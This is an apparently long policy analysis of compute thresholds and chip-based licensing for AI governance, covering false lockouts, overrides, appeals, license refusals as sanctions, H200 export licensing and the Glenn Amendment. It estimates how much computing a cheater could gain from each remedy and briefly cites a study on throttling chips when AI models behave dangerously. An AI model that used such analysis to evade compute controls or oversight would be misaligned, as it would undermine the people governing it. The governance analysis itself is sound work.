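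Scher and colleagues would slow the drift itself by banning research that makes AI training more efficient. They also set the initial limit slightly below the computing used for leading models in August 2025, which leaves some room for progress that the ban fails to stop. The head of the treaty's technical body could make urgent changes to the FLOP thresholds immediately. These changes would expire after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approved them, and either the United States or China could block approval. This is much faster than waiting for five signatures and for every owner to install an update, but it gives one official considerable temporary power.

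### How governments have revised thresholds

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware, according to the unofficial copy on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. It can also designate individual models as posing systemic risk (PPC Land, 2025), so it can cover a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

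The European Commission can revise the threshold but has been slow to do so. In July 2025, it was preparing to brief member states on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The following February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. Parliament and the member states amended other parts of the Act that July. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on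 AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The European debate also shows that people can agree a threshold is out of date and still disagree about which way to move it. France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies, but gains in training efficiency are a reason to lower it. The right direction depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to identify the few most advanced models in the world has to rise as developers use more computing, while one meant to catch every model that could help someone build a biological weapon has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Five approvers with different purposes could therefore deadlock even if they agreed on all the facts.

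The American reporting threshold was easier to change. Executive Order 14110 set it at 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Secretary of Commerce could revise both numbers, and Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Under a ruleset with five approvers, a new president could block changes but could not repeal the limit alone. Supporters of binding rules would consider this an advantage, though voters who had elected the president to repeal the limit might disagree.

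US export controls show how often governments may have to revise the thresholds that determine which chips are covered. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted chips that reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the restricted A100 but transferred data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

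A year later the department dropped the transfer test and added one for processing power relative to chip area. Aarne and Petrie consider this revision successful because buyers who had legally avoided the controls now had to smuggle chips. Some legal avoidance continued, since Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. In January 2026, the department relaxed its policy and began to consider sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case, although the H200's score is more than three times the 2022 threshold.

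One department could make each of these changes by itself. If closing the A800 gap had required every approver's signature, a state that benefited from the gap could have kept it open.

| Threshold | What happens above it | Who can change it | If they don't agree on a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer has extra duties | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | The old number stays |
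| Executive Order 14110, 10²⁶ operations | The developer had to report the model | The Secretary of Commerce, until the president revoked the order | The old number stayed |
| Scher and colleagues' draft, 10²⁴ FLOP | Training is illegal | The technical body's head for thirty days, then the United States and China together | The old number returns |
| Aarne and Petrie's ruleset, any agreed number | The chips refuse to continue | All approvers | A majority extends the old rules, or they lapse |

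### Whether to limit computing at all

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for thresholds to work well. Scher and colleagues, who support a strict limit, provide some of the best evidence for her view. They estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, which was close to the frontier in 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than half the EU's threshold and one twenty-fifth of the former American one.

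The proposed thresholds also differ widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety (2025)* compares treaty proposals that would reserve the largest training runs for an international laboratory, one above 10²³ FLOP and another above 10²⁴. *Taking control (2023)* also sets the threshold at 10²⁴, on the grounds that most AI development needs far less, and proposes that the international laboratory update it as techniques improve. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because, they say, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

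Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers will miss unknown ones, whereas a compute limit applies to both. Efficiency gains are also less of a problem for thresholds if the aim is to govern only the most advanced models at any given time, as Aarne and Petrie propose, because a better training method usually helps the largest developers too.

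*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, offers a narrower defense: use compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not to determine by itself which safety measures a developer must take. The EU threshold fits this description fairly well, since it creates a presumption and the Commission can look at individual models. Bertuzzi reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts wanted to let developers rebut this presumption.

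If a chip blocks every run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold alone determines the outcome, so an error in it does more harm. A rule that pauses a run at 10²⁶ FLOP until the model passes an evaluation is closer to what Heim and Koessler recommend. Under that rule, the approvers would have to agree on and revise both the threshold and the evaluation.

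## False triggers, appeals and overrides

A chip that enforces a simple FLOP limit or requires a passed evaluation will sometimes stop work that people would have wanted to continue. This can happen in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The mechanism may malfunction. A meter miscounts, a license file arrives damaged, or the regulator's server fails to sign anything. The remedy is repair.

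The mechanism may also work correctly but enforce a rule that is too broad. For example, a small model trained on text from a large one could inherit the large model's receipt and be counted as having reached 10²⁶ FLOP before its own training began. The chip has no fault to repair, so someone has to revise the rule.

Finally, the user may have broken a sound rule for a good reason. Suppose a developer discovers that people are using its public model to break into hospital computers. It starts retraining the model at once, without waiting for a required evaluation. The approvers might want to keep the rule but waive it this once.

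The wrong remedy can do harm. If officials grant a waiver to a user whose meter is faulty, the same fault may stop the next user. If they rewrite the rule to suit one developer's emergency, every developer gets the exception. In each case the owner sees only that the chip has stopped, so someone has to find out why before choosing a remedy.

### Independent and shared faults

Suppose the 29,000 chips in the reference cluster renew their licenses every week, and one renewal in 10,000 fails. If the failures are independent, the expected number of locked chips in each round is:

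29,000 × 0.0001 = 2.9

The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.9999²⁹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 94 percent

One locked chip can stall a synchronized training run because the other chips need its results. For a 99 percent chance of completing all 14 weekly rounds in a 100-day run without a lockout, the cluster would need a failure rate of about one in 40 million.

In practice, operators could tolerate a much higher rate of false triggers, since hardware faults already stop large runs such as Llama 3's several times a day. When that happens, they replace the failed part and resume from a saved copy of the model. Three more failures a week would make little difference if the spare chips had valid licenses.

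Some protections against tampering could make lockouts more common. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and needs its own license. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the chip, but an honest owner also needs those blocks to work. For a chip with 10,000 blocks to fail no more than once in 10,000 renewals, each block could fail only about once in 100 million. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work, but expects chipmakers to control this risk with the methods they already use for other circuits.

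Redundancy can also prevent false lockouts. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, made by rival blocs, that locks if their outputs differ. If each processor made an error once in 1,000 checks, the device would lock about twice in 1,000 checks. With the three-processor vote that Petrie and Aarne suggest, two would have to fail together, which would happen about three times in a million (3 × 0.001²). A cheater would have to corrupt two processors in either design. The vote therefore prevents most false lockouts with little loss of security, unless all three processors have the same bug.

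A shared fault is much more serious. Regulators might protect against key theft by giving their signing key a certificate, a digital document that marks the key as valid until a set date. If nobody replaced the certificate in time, every chip, including the spares, would reject its next license. A day-long outage would lose as much chip time as 192 years of the independent failures described above, if each of those also lasted a day.

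Expired certificates have caused large outages. In December 2018, one in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people, including customers of O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan. In March of that year, another had disabled Oculus Rift virtual reality headsets around the world. The expired certificate also blocked Oculus's updater, so users had to install a patch by hand. A licensing system would need a recovery method that still works when its normal signing system fails.

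Petrie suggests that regulators could keep backup copies of their private keys in different places, because losing every copy would permanently disable the chips. He also proposes using different keys for different batches of chips to defend against theft, and this could also limit the effects of an expired certificate to one batch. He suggests that licenses could last for days, giving engineers time to restore a broken connection or deliver new files by satellite or on a storage device. But each block's allowance resets to zero when the chip loses power, so a power cut would eliminate that extra time across the whole cluster.

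A false tamper response can be impossible to reverse. Scher and colleagues' figure for 16 H100s implies a price of about $31,000 per chip. At that price, three faulty sensors that destroyed their chips would cost the owner about $93,000, and a sensor bug that destroyed the whole cluster would cost about $900 million. Erasing a chip's private key would be a safer response to a doubtful signal, since a trusted workshop might be able to inspect the chip and install a new key.

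### The base-rate problem

Checking a license is simple, but a program that looks for forbidden training has to interpret uncertain evidence. If violations are rare, even an accurate program will mostly flag people who have done nothing wrong.

Suppose 5 of 10,000 workloads break a rule. The program detects 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted workloads.

| | Workloads | Flagged | Not flagged |
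|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| Permitted work | 9,995 | 99.95 | 9,895.05 |
| Total | 10,000 | 104.7 | 9,895.3 |

About 4.5 percent of alarms (4.75 ÷ 104.7) are real. If every alarm locked the chips involved, the program would stop about 21 permitted workloads for each violation it stopped. Automatic lockouts would be worthwhile only if stopping a violation prevented at least 21 times as much harm as a false lockout caused. That might be true of a computation that could start a pandemic, but probably not of a late report.

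The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested on chip counters had a false alarm rate of about 3 percent, so only 1.6 percent of its alarms would be real in this example. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05 percent.

A second check with the same error rates, and with errors independent of the first program's, would confirm about 4.5 of the violations and one permitted workload. This would raise the share of confirmed alarms that are real to about 82 percent. But two programs that read the same power meter would probably make many of the same mistakes. An engineer's examination of the developer's code would provide more independent evidence, but it would take longer and reveal more of the developer's secrets.

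### Letting some work continue

A grace period lets chips keep working for a short time after a renewal fails. The rules fix its length, so nobody has to decide anything during the emergency. Three days would have covered either of the 2018 outages, but would also let a cheater perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the reference cluster. The chips could subtract this work from the next license. An honest owner would lose nothing, and a cheater could use the grace period only once before needing a new license.

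For longer interruptions, Petrie and colleagues suggest the baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights because it would guarantee every owner some computing. One version would allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. The cluster would have to be either too small to do anything highly dangerous or no larger than what malicious actors could assemble from unrestricted chips anyway.

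If the baseline allowed sets of 256 chips, the owner of the reference cluster could divide it into 113 sets and continue working almost immediately. A cheater could use the sets to train many small models, or try to combine them into one larger run over the slow connections between them.

The baseline would have to be nearly free of errors from the start, because owners who found a loophole could refuse the correction and let their normal ruleset expire. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider a baseline very difficult to include in early devices. This is unfortunate, because those devices will probably have the most bugs and false triggers.

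The baseline could also allow particular workloads permanently, at any scale. Authorities might sign a weather simulation, or a finished AI model running with specified safeguards. Petrie and colleagues point out that if the authorities approved most popular models, most chips that serve users could run without a license. A failed renewal would then affect only chips used for development or other unapproved work. If those chips made up a fifth of the reference cluster, the expected number of lockouts per round would fall from 2.9 to about 0.6.

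But permanent approval is risky, because people may discover a model's dangers long after its release. A cheater could keep using an approved model for harmful purposes that its safeguards failed to block. Petrie and colleagues also warn that states that can approve their own workloads could undermine an international agreement.

### Slowing a chip down

When something seems wrong, a chip could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on a simulated A100. The paper is mainly about AI models that behave dangerously, but the method could also limit the damage from a false trigger.

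The effect of restricting the chip's access to data in its fast internal memory depended on what the AI model was doing. Reducing the size of one memory area by seven-eighths slowed the processing of a user's question by 80 percent, but slowed the writing of the answer by only 3 percent. Adding a delay to the same memory had almost exactly the opposite effect. A regulator that wanted to slow both stages would have to combine the methods.

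Most of the six non-AI programs in the test slowed far less than the AI work, so a hospital that shared the chip for image processing might hardly notice. The slowdown stabilized within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. Even the longer time is only about 57 microseconds at the A100's usual speed. (The paper's figure of 50 milliseconds is nearly a thousand times too high.)

An 80 percent slowdown would cut the reference cluster to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP per day. An honest company could keep serving some of its users while it contested the decision. A cheater would need about 50 days to perform another 10²⁵ FLOP, which would give investigators more time than a grace period at full speed.

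Slowing only a few chips would be less useful in a synchronized run, because the other 28,997 would have to wait for the three slow ones. The whole run could drop to about a fifth of its speed until the operator replaced them.

Ma and colleagues tested only inference, so the effect on training is unknown. They also leave the choice of trigger for the slowdown to others. If the trigger were a program with a 1 percent false alarm rate, the base-rate problem would remain, although each mistake would do less damage.

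### An override that needs several keys

In some emergencies, a person needs to restore full service quickly. A temporary license could require signatures from several keyholders, so that bribing or threatening one official would not be enough to unlock a cheater's chips.

The number of signatures required for an override affects speed as well as security. Suppose there are six keyholders, as in Foster's plan for licenses, and each has a 90 percent chance of being available to sign within a day. If all six had to sign, the chance of issuing an override that day would be only 53 percent. If any four were enough, it would be 98 percent. These figures assume that the keyholders agree the override is justified.

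Aarne and Petrie mention that a license from any one of several major states could be enough to keep chips running. An owner's chips would then stop only if all of those states refused a license. This would protect owners well against mistakes, but a cheater would need only one friendly government.

The override would also need its own public keys on the chip, and preferably its own checking circuit. If it relied on the same certificate or faulty code as an ordinary license, both could fail at once, as happened with the Oculus updater. To limit abuse, each override could list the chips it covered and expire after a week. If the owner of the reference cluster tricked the keyholders into signing one, the cluster could still perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before it expired.

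| Remedy | Who decides | How fast it works | What a cheater gains on the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day grace period | The rule's authors, in advance | Work never stops | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Baseline ruleset for 256-chip sets | The approvers, in advance | Almost immediately | 113 small clusters, for as long as the baseline lasts |
| Permanently approved workloads | The authorities that sign them, in advance | Immediately, for those workloads | Continued use of a model that may prove dangerous |
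| 80 percent slowdown | Whoever controls the trigger | In microseconds | About 2 × 10²³ FLOP per day |
| One-week override by four of six keyholders | The keyholders | Probably within a day | About 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

### From lockout to restored service

None of these remedies determines who was right, so an owner also needs a way to appeal. The technical proposals offer little guidance on appeals, and neither of Petrie's two licensing designs includes them. In the firmware version, Petrie does not specify who would decide on licenses, except that it probably should not be the manufacturers, which might worry about bad publicity if they refused a customer. His paper on security blocks does not cover authorization decisions. Ansari reports that researchers have proposed sharing the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions but have not designed this in detail.

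These designs therefore leave open what reasons the owner would receive, who would have to prove what, how soon a decision would come, whether the chips could run in the meantime, and who would pay for a mistake.

A workable appeal might have six steps:

1. The chip produces a signed record of the check that failed, including the firmware version, license number and any relevant count. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip reports only that it has no license.
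2. The regulator's computer compares the record with its own files. If it had already approved the chip and the license was lost or damaged, it signs a replacement within minutes. If hundreds of chips report the same problem, it alerts the engineers and the keyholders.
3. If the files do not explain the lockout, the chip runs slowly or under the baseline ruleset while people investigate.
4. An independent engineer determines whether the mechanism malfunctioned.
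5. If it worked correctly, a panel considers whether the rule was meant to cover this work and, if so, whether the developer had a good excuse.
6. The panel publishes its reasons by a fixed deadline. It then confirms the lockout or signs an exception for particular chips and a particular amount of work. The losing side can ask a different panel to review the decision.

Computers could handle the first three steps, but the fourth and fifth need people. If a chip's usage meters disagreed, for example, the cause might be a failing clock or an owner who had tampered with the wiring, and someone would have to examine the chip to find out. In the fifth step, someone has to judge the purpose of the rule and the developer's honesty, which a chip can't measure.

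Winning the appeal will not help unless the chip can accept the result, so the original ruleset would have to recognize signed exceptions. Otherwise, the owner might have to wait for all five approvers to sign a new ruleset. If the panel found that the rule was too broad, it could grant the owner an exception and ask the approvers to revise the rule for everyone.

### The EU's rebuttal procedure

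The EU's AI Act already has a procedure for cases in which a compute threshold catches the wrong model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model's specific characteristics mean that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must support this claim with evidence. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can suspend the decision during the case but do not do so automatically.

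This procedure deals with overly broad rules, so it would suit the fifth step of the appeal. It would not help a developer whose chip had malfunctioned, and it does not excuse a developer that had an urgent reason to train a model it admits is risky.

It is also designed for much milder consequences. Crossing the threshold gives the developer extra duties, but the chips keep running while the Commission considers the evidence, and the Act sets no deadline for its answer. If the chips stopped instead, the reference cluster would lose about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of work for every week of deliberation. Under a separate route, developers of models that the Commission has designated individually must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and they need new reasons. In a six-month lockout, the cluster would lose about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost two full training runs.

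The most useful feature to copy is early notification. Developers plan large runs in advance, so they can usually predict when they will reach a limit. If the developer of the 100-day run applied for an exception on the first day, the panel would have more than three months to decide before the chips reached 10²⁶ FLOP. The panel could settle most disputes about a rule's breadth this way, without a lockout. Malfunctions and emergencies would still need the faster procedure, because developers cannot predict them.

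## Whether refusing to renew a license is a hidden sanction

A license can also lapse because someone chose not to sign a new one. The chip then stops just as it would after a server failure, so a deliberate refusal can look like a technical failure. Critics can therefore argue that refusing renewal is a hidden sanction.

A regulator can stop a developer's chips by letting a license expire, without having to find a breach, give reasons or record who decided. To impose a fine, it would normally have to name a rule, show that the developer broke it and issue a decision that the developer can challenge. When a license expires, the developer has to seek relief while its chips are off, and the reference cluster loses about 10²⁴ FLOP of computation a day.

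The designers are open about this. Petrie and colleagues call a license requirement for general use "effectively a remote off-switch".

A regulator can also apply pressure without refusing. If it signs ten days late, the cluster loses 10²⁵ FLOP, and officials can blame their workload. It can add a condition, such as another safety test or something unrelated to safety, like dropping a lawsuit. It can cut the license term from 182 days to seven, which gives it 52 chances a year to refuse instead of two. The developer still has a license, so it may have no decision to appeal.

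### Prevention or penalty

Al Ramiah and colleagues class chip licensing as proactive enforcement, which prevents violations rather than responding to them, as fines and seizures do. They compare it to income tax that an employer withholds from wages. On this view, refusing to renew a license protects the public and is not a punishment.

That is convincing for a new applicant, who is no worse off after a refusal than before. But the owner of the reference cluster has spent about $900 million expecting to use it, and a refusal takes that use away. The tax comparison also assumes a published formula. An employer can't withhold more because it dislikes an employee's politics, and the employee can reclaim any excess.

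Defenders of licensing can reply that renewal could work much the same way. The regulator could publish its criteria, such as a registered address and an audit within the past year. It could be required to state which criterion an owner had failed, which would give an appeal panel a specific reason to review. Licenses could also renew by default unless an official objected by a deadline.

Under the EU's Services Directive, an authorization generally counts as granted if the authority doesn't answer in time, although countries can make exceptions. A chip needs a signature to keep running, so the same default would require a server that signs each renewal unless an official has entered an objection. An official who wanted to avoid giving reasons could still switch off the server, unless other authorities ran copies of it. Default renewal would help smugglers whom nobody had noticed. These measures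 would not stop a regulator from using renewal as a sanction, but they would make the sanction much harder to hide.

### How many signatures a license needs

Petrie and colleagues mention that a license might need a signature from any one of several governments, from a majority or from all of them. Suppose there are five authorities, and each independently refuses 10 percent of the time. The chance that a chip loses its license at a given renewal is:

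- if any one signature is enough: 0.1⁵ = 0.001 percent
- if three are needed: (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 percent
- if all five are needed: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

The differences grow with repeated renewals. Over a year of monthly licenses, the chance of at least one lapse is about 0.01 percent, 10 percent and 99.8 percent respectively. The most lenient authority decides the outcome when only one signature is required, and the strictest decides it when all five are.

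Real refusals would not be independent. Allies share intelligence and pressure one another, and one government may refuse because another has. Suppose three of the five authorities are allies that always decide together.

| Signatures needed | Chance of a lapse if all five decide independently | Chance if three always decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Three | 0.9% | 10% |
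| All five | 41% | 27% |

Under majority rule, the alliance makes a lapse almost 12 times as likely, because the three allies can block a license on their own. Refusals would also depend on who owns the chips. A government that refuses 10 percent of all renewals might approve every request from its own companies and reject most requests from a rival's companies.

### Location locks

A location lock puts a chip into a restricted mode if a timed signal doesn't show that the chip is close enough to a landmark. Petrie and colleagues class these locks as discretionary, even though they seem to leave little room for choice, because whoever controls the landmarks can decide which locations count as allowed. If the message identifies the chip, the landmark can also shut down that particular chip by not replying.

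A late reply would have the same effect. If a chip needs an answer within 10 milliseconds and the answer normally takes 8, a landmark would lock the chip by delaying its answer another 5 milliseconds, and the owner might blame a slow network.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could send anonymous messages or accept landmarks run by several states. Aarne and Petrie think a lock could give the servers' owner some control over locations without letting it discriminate among devices. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that an authority could refuse to answer anonymous messages. Landmarks run by rival states offer stronger protection, provided that more than one is close enough to the chip.

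### Proving that nobody signed

Governments may want to prove that they have refused a license. Suppose a state says it has lost 500 chips, and its rivals suspect it has moved them to a secret data center. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". If the state could prove that nobody had issued licenses for those chips, its rivals would know that the chips were not running, unless someone had broken the chips' protections.

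A license proves its own existence, but Petrie and colleagues note that proving no license exists is harder. Signing a license file leaves no trace on the signing key, and an official could deliver the file by hand. One solution would be to record licenses in a public log and have chips accept a license only with proof that it was logged. Web browsers such as Chrome already require something similar for website certificates. The log would show that nobody had licensed a chip, but not whether an official had refused the application or never opened it.

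### Vetoes as bargaining tools

In one proposal, withholding a license is openly a means of pressure. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the other's AI computing by refusing to sign licenses. They don't expect the blocs to use the veto regularly, but it would give a bloc that had fallen behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

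Suppose the leading bloc has ten reference clusters and the other has one. If each refused to sign the other's licenses, the leader would lose 10²⁵ FLOP a day and its rival 10²⁴. The leader might therefore prefer to negotiate, especially if its licenses were about to expire. But the threat would be much weaker if the leader had a large stock of legacy chips, which need no license.

Aarne and Petrie compare the arrangement to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Refusing a license would be less violent and easier to reverse than sabotage. A veto limited to new kinds of training runs or much larger deployments of existing models would spare ordinary users, but Aarne and Petrie say it would be difficult to implement.

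### The H20 and H200 licenses

The US Commerce Department already licenses exports of AI chips, and its licensing record shows how a government uses the power to withhold approval. The record can't show how much harm a lapsed chip license would do, because refusing an export license doesn't shut down a chip that someone is already using.

The policy changed direction several times, and none of the changes required a finding that Nvidia had broken a rule. In April 2025, the government began requiring a license for the H20. Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the controls, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). That August, the department began issuing licenses under an agreement that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could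 also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

The department dropped its presumption of denial in January 2026 and published criteria for the H200. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the total processing power exported to China had to be less than half of what went to American customers, which is easy to check. Buyers also needed "sufficient" security procedures, which left more to officials' judgment. The chips had to be sent through an American laboratory for testing, which let the government collect a 25 percent tariff on them.

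Another limit seems to have been uniform but unpublished. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May that each approved company could buy up to 75,000 chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* describes license records, published in November, that include several approvals for exactly 75,000 chips. Mayer Brown's account of the January rule doesn't mention this limit.

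Delay was also enough to hold up sales. By February, the Commerce Department had completed its analysis, but the State Department was pressing for tougher restrictions, according to a Financial Times report cited in Asia Financial's *Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China Delayed Again on Security Review*. Chinese customers put off ordering until they knew whether they would get licenses and on what terms. Late that month, Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China.

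Political pressure could also speed up approvals. Two senior Democrats objected in a letter, quoted in Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, that the president had directed the department to approve H200 licenses. According to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the official overseeing export controls, had pressed staff to approve sales faster. These claims come from political opponents and anonymous sources, so they are weaker evidence than the published rule.

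H200 sales needed approval from both Washington and Beijing, because Beijing controlled imports. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved foreign chips selectively, in some cases on condition that the buyer also purchased Chinese ones. By May, Washington had cleared about ten companies, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, and the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Engadget, citing Reuters, reports that unspecified changes on the American side had prompted that guidance. One government's caution had therefore led to the other's, contrary to the assumption that their refusals were independent. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, and Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips without saying why.

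The H200 record supports critics of licensing more than its defenders. The department published detailed criteria, yet political decisions still affected who could buy the chips and when. But licenses for sales to a strategic rival are among the most political a government can issue. Renewals for an American company training models at home might be far more routine.

### When an authority doesn't answer

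The US Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this to specific actions that the law requires an agency to take. A court can therefore order a regulator to answer an application, but normally can't order it to approve the application if the law leaves that choice to the regulator.

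The same Act's definition of "sanction" supports the critics, because it includes withholding relief, and the Act counts a license as a form of relief. If someone applies in time to renew a license for a continuing activity, the Act also keeps the old license valid until the agency decides. But a chip that checks only for an unexpired signature would stop anyway, even though its owner's license was still legally valid. To prevent this, a licensing law would have to require the regulator to sign temporary licenses while it considered an application.

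American chip owners might not even get these protections. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions on renewal and delay. If Congress based operating licenses on that law, it would have to add equivalent safeguards.

In the EU, someone who wants to sue an institution for failing to act must first call on it to act and then wait two months. The reference cluster would lose about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. If the institution refuses, the applicant has to challenge the refusal in a different kind of case. An international scheme would be even harder to challenge in court, since an American judge could not order China to sign a license.

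### A record that could show the difference

Even Congress has struggled to get a full account of export licensing. In November 2020, the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for licensing data on every Chinese company on a US trade blacklist. The following May, the Commerce Department sent data on only two, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. In *BIS Oversight Request Renewal*, McCaul (2023), then the committee's chairman, complained that some requests were more than a year overdue. In July 2026, Kessler said the department had given Congress a list of H200 applications, but the list was confidential, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

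The committee made the H200 data public that November, which Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* describes as unusual. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and equivalent AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the department approved 879,000, or about 26 percent. That percentage alone doesn't show whether officials refused the remaining applications or didn't answer them.

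When the committee released the Huawei and SMIC data in 2021, the department's export control bureau objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time risks politicizing the licensing process". Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported that the data covered 301 licenses worth almost $103 billion. The objection is reasonable, but it also supports publishing a continuous record.

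For operating licenses, that record would need to include every application, even those that an owner withdrew or the regulator never answered. Each entry would list the dates of the application and the decision, the length of the license, any new conditions, the reasons for the decision and the name of each authority that signed or declined. Reviewers could then check whether waiting times grew during trade disputes, or whether owners who met the same criteria got different results. If 20 of 1,000 renewals failed in one country and 60 of 1,000 in another with equally compliant owners, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

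Statistics would be less useful for the largest owners, because there are so few of them that a regulator could single out one company without leaving a pattern. An independent panel could instead re-decide a sample of past applications without knowing who the owners were. If it agreed with the regulator in nearly every case, renewal would be close to routine. If it often disagreed, and the regulator's decisions in those cases mostly hurt owners from rival states or companies in dispute with the government, that would be strong evidence that the regulator was using renewals as a sanction.

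## Whether automatic sanctions elsewhere removed political judgment

An official who has to sign each license renewal can make a political decision every time. A rule that takes effect without a signature seems to prevent officials from excusing friends or punishing rivals once everyone has agreed on the test. Skeptics reply that automation only moves political judgment elsewhere, because people still write the rule, control the information that triggers it and decide whether to override it.

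Skeptics can always say that political judgment remains, since someone has to write every rule. A better test is whether an automatic rule led to a different outcome from the one that the people in charge would otherwise have chosen. Governments have written automatic penalties for decades, and in 2016 a cryptocurrency network ran a rule that needed no officials. In each case, it matters who set the trigger, who certified the facts, whether the consequence took effect, and who undid or contested it.

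### The Glenn Amendment and the 1998 nuclear tests

The Glenn Amendment, which the US Congress adopted in 1977, orders the president to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to any country outside the five recognized nuclear powers that explodes a nuclear device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, the law covers countries that had not exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, and a device counts if its design would release more nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. As the law stood in 1998, the president could delay the sanctions once, for up to 30 days of a congressional session. He could not waive them on his own authority, and the law provided no way to end them.

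India announced nuclear tests on May 11 and 13, 1998, and President Clinton imposed sanctions on May 13, the first time a president had used the law. Pakistan announced tests on May 28 and 30, and he imposed sanctions on May 30.

The lack of a waiver probably mattered. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) reports that American aid reached Pakistan between 1982 and 1990 only because presidents used waivers. But Clinton might have imposed sanctions over the tests anyway, since he did not use even the short delay the law allowed.

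The sanctions also apply only if the president determines that a test took place. That was easy when both governments had announced their tests. It was much harder in September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash south of Africa that resembled the flash of a nuclear explosion. A White House panel concluded that the flash probably didn't come from one, some government scientists disagreed, and no sanctions followed.

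Officials then had to carry out the sanctions, and they did not announce a general plan until June 18. The law required the United States to "oppose" loans to the two countries from international financial institutions, but in July officials said they would only abstain from the vote on an International Monetary Fund loan to Pakistan, which they considered enough to comply.

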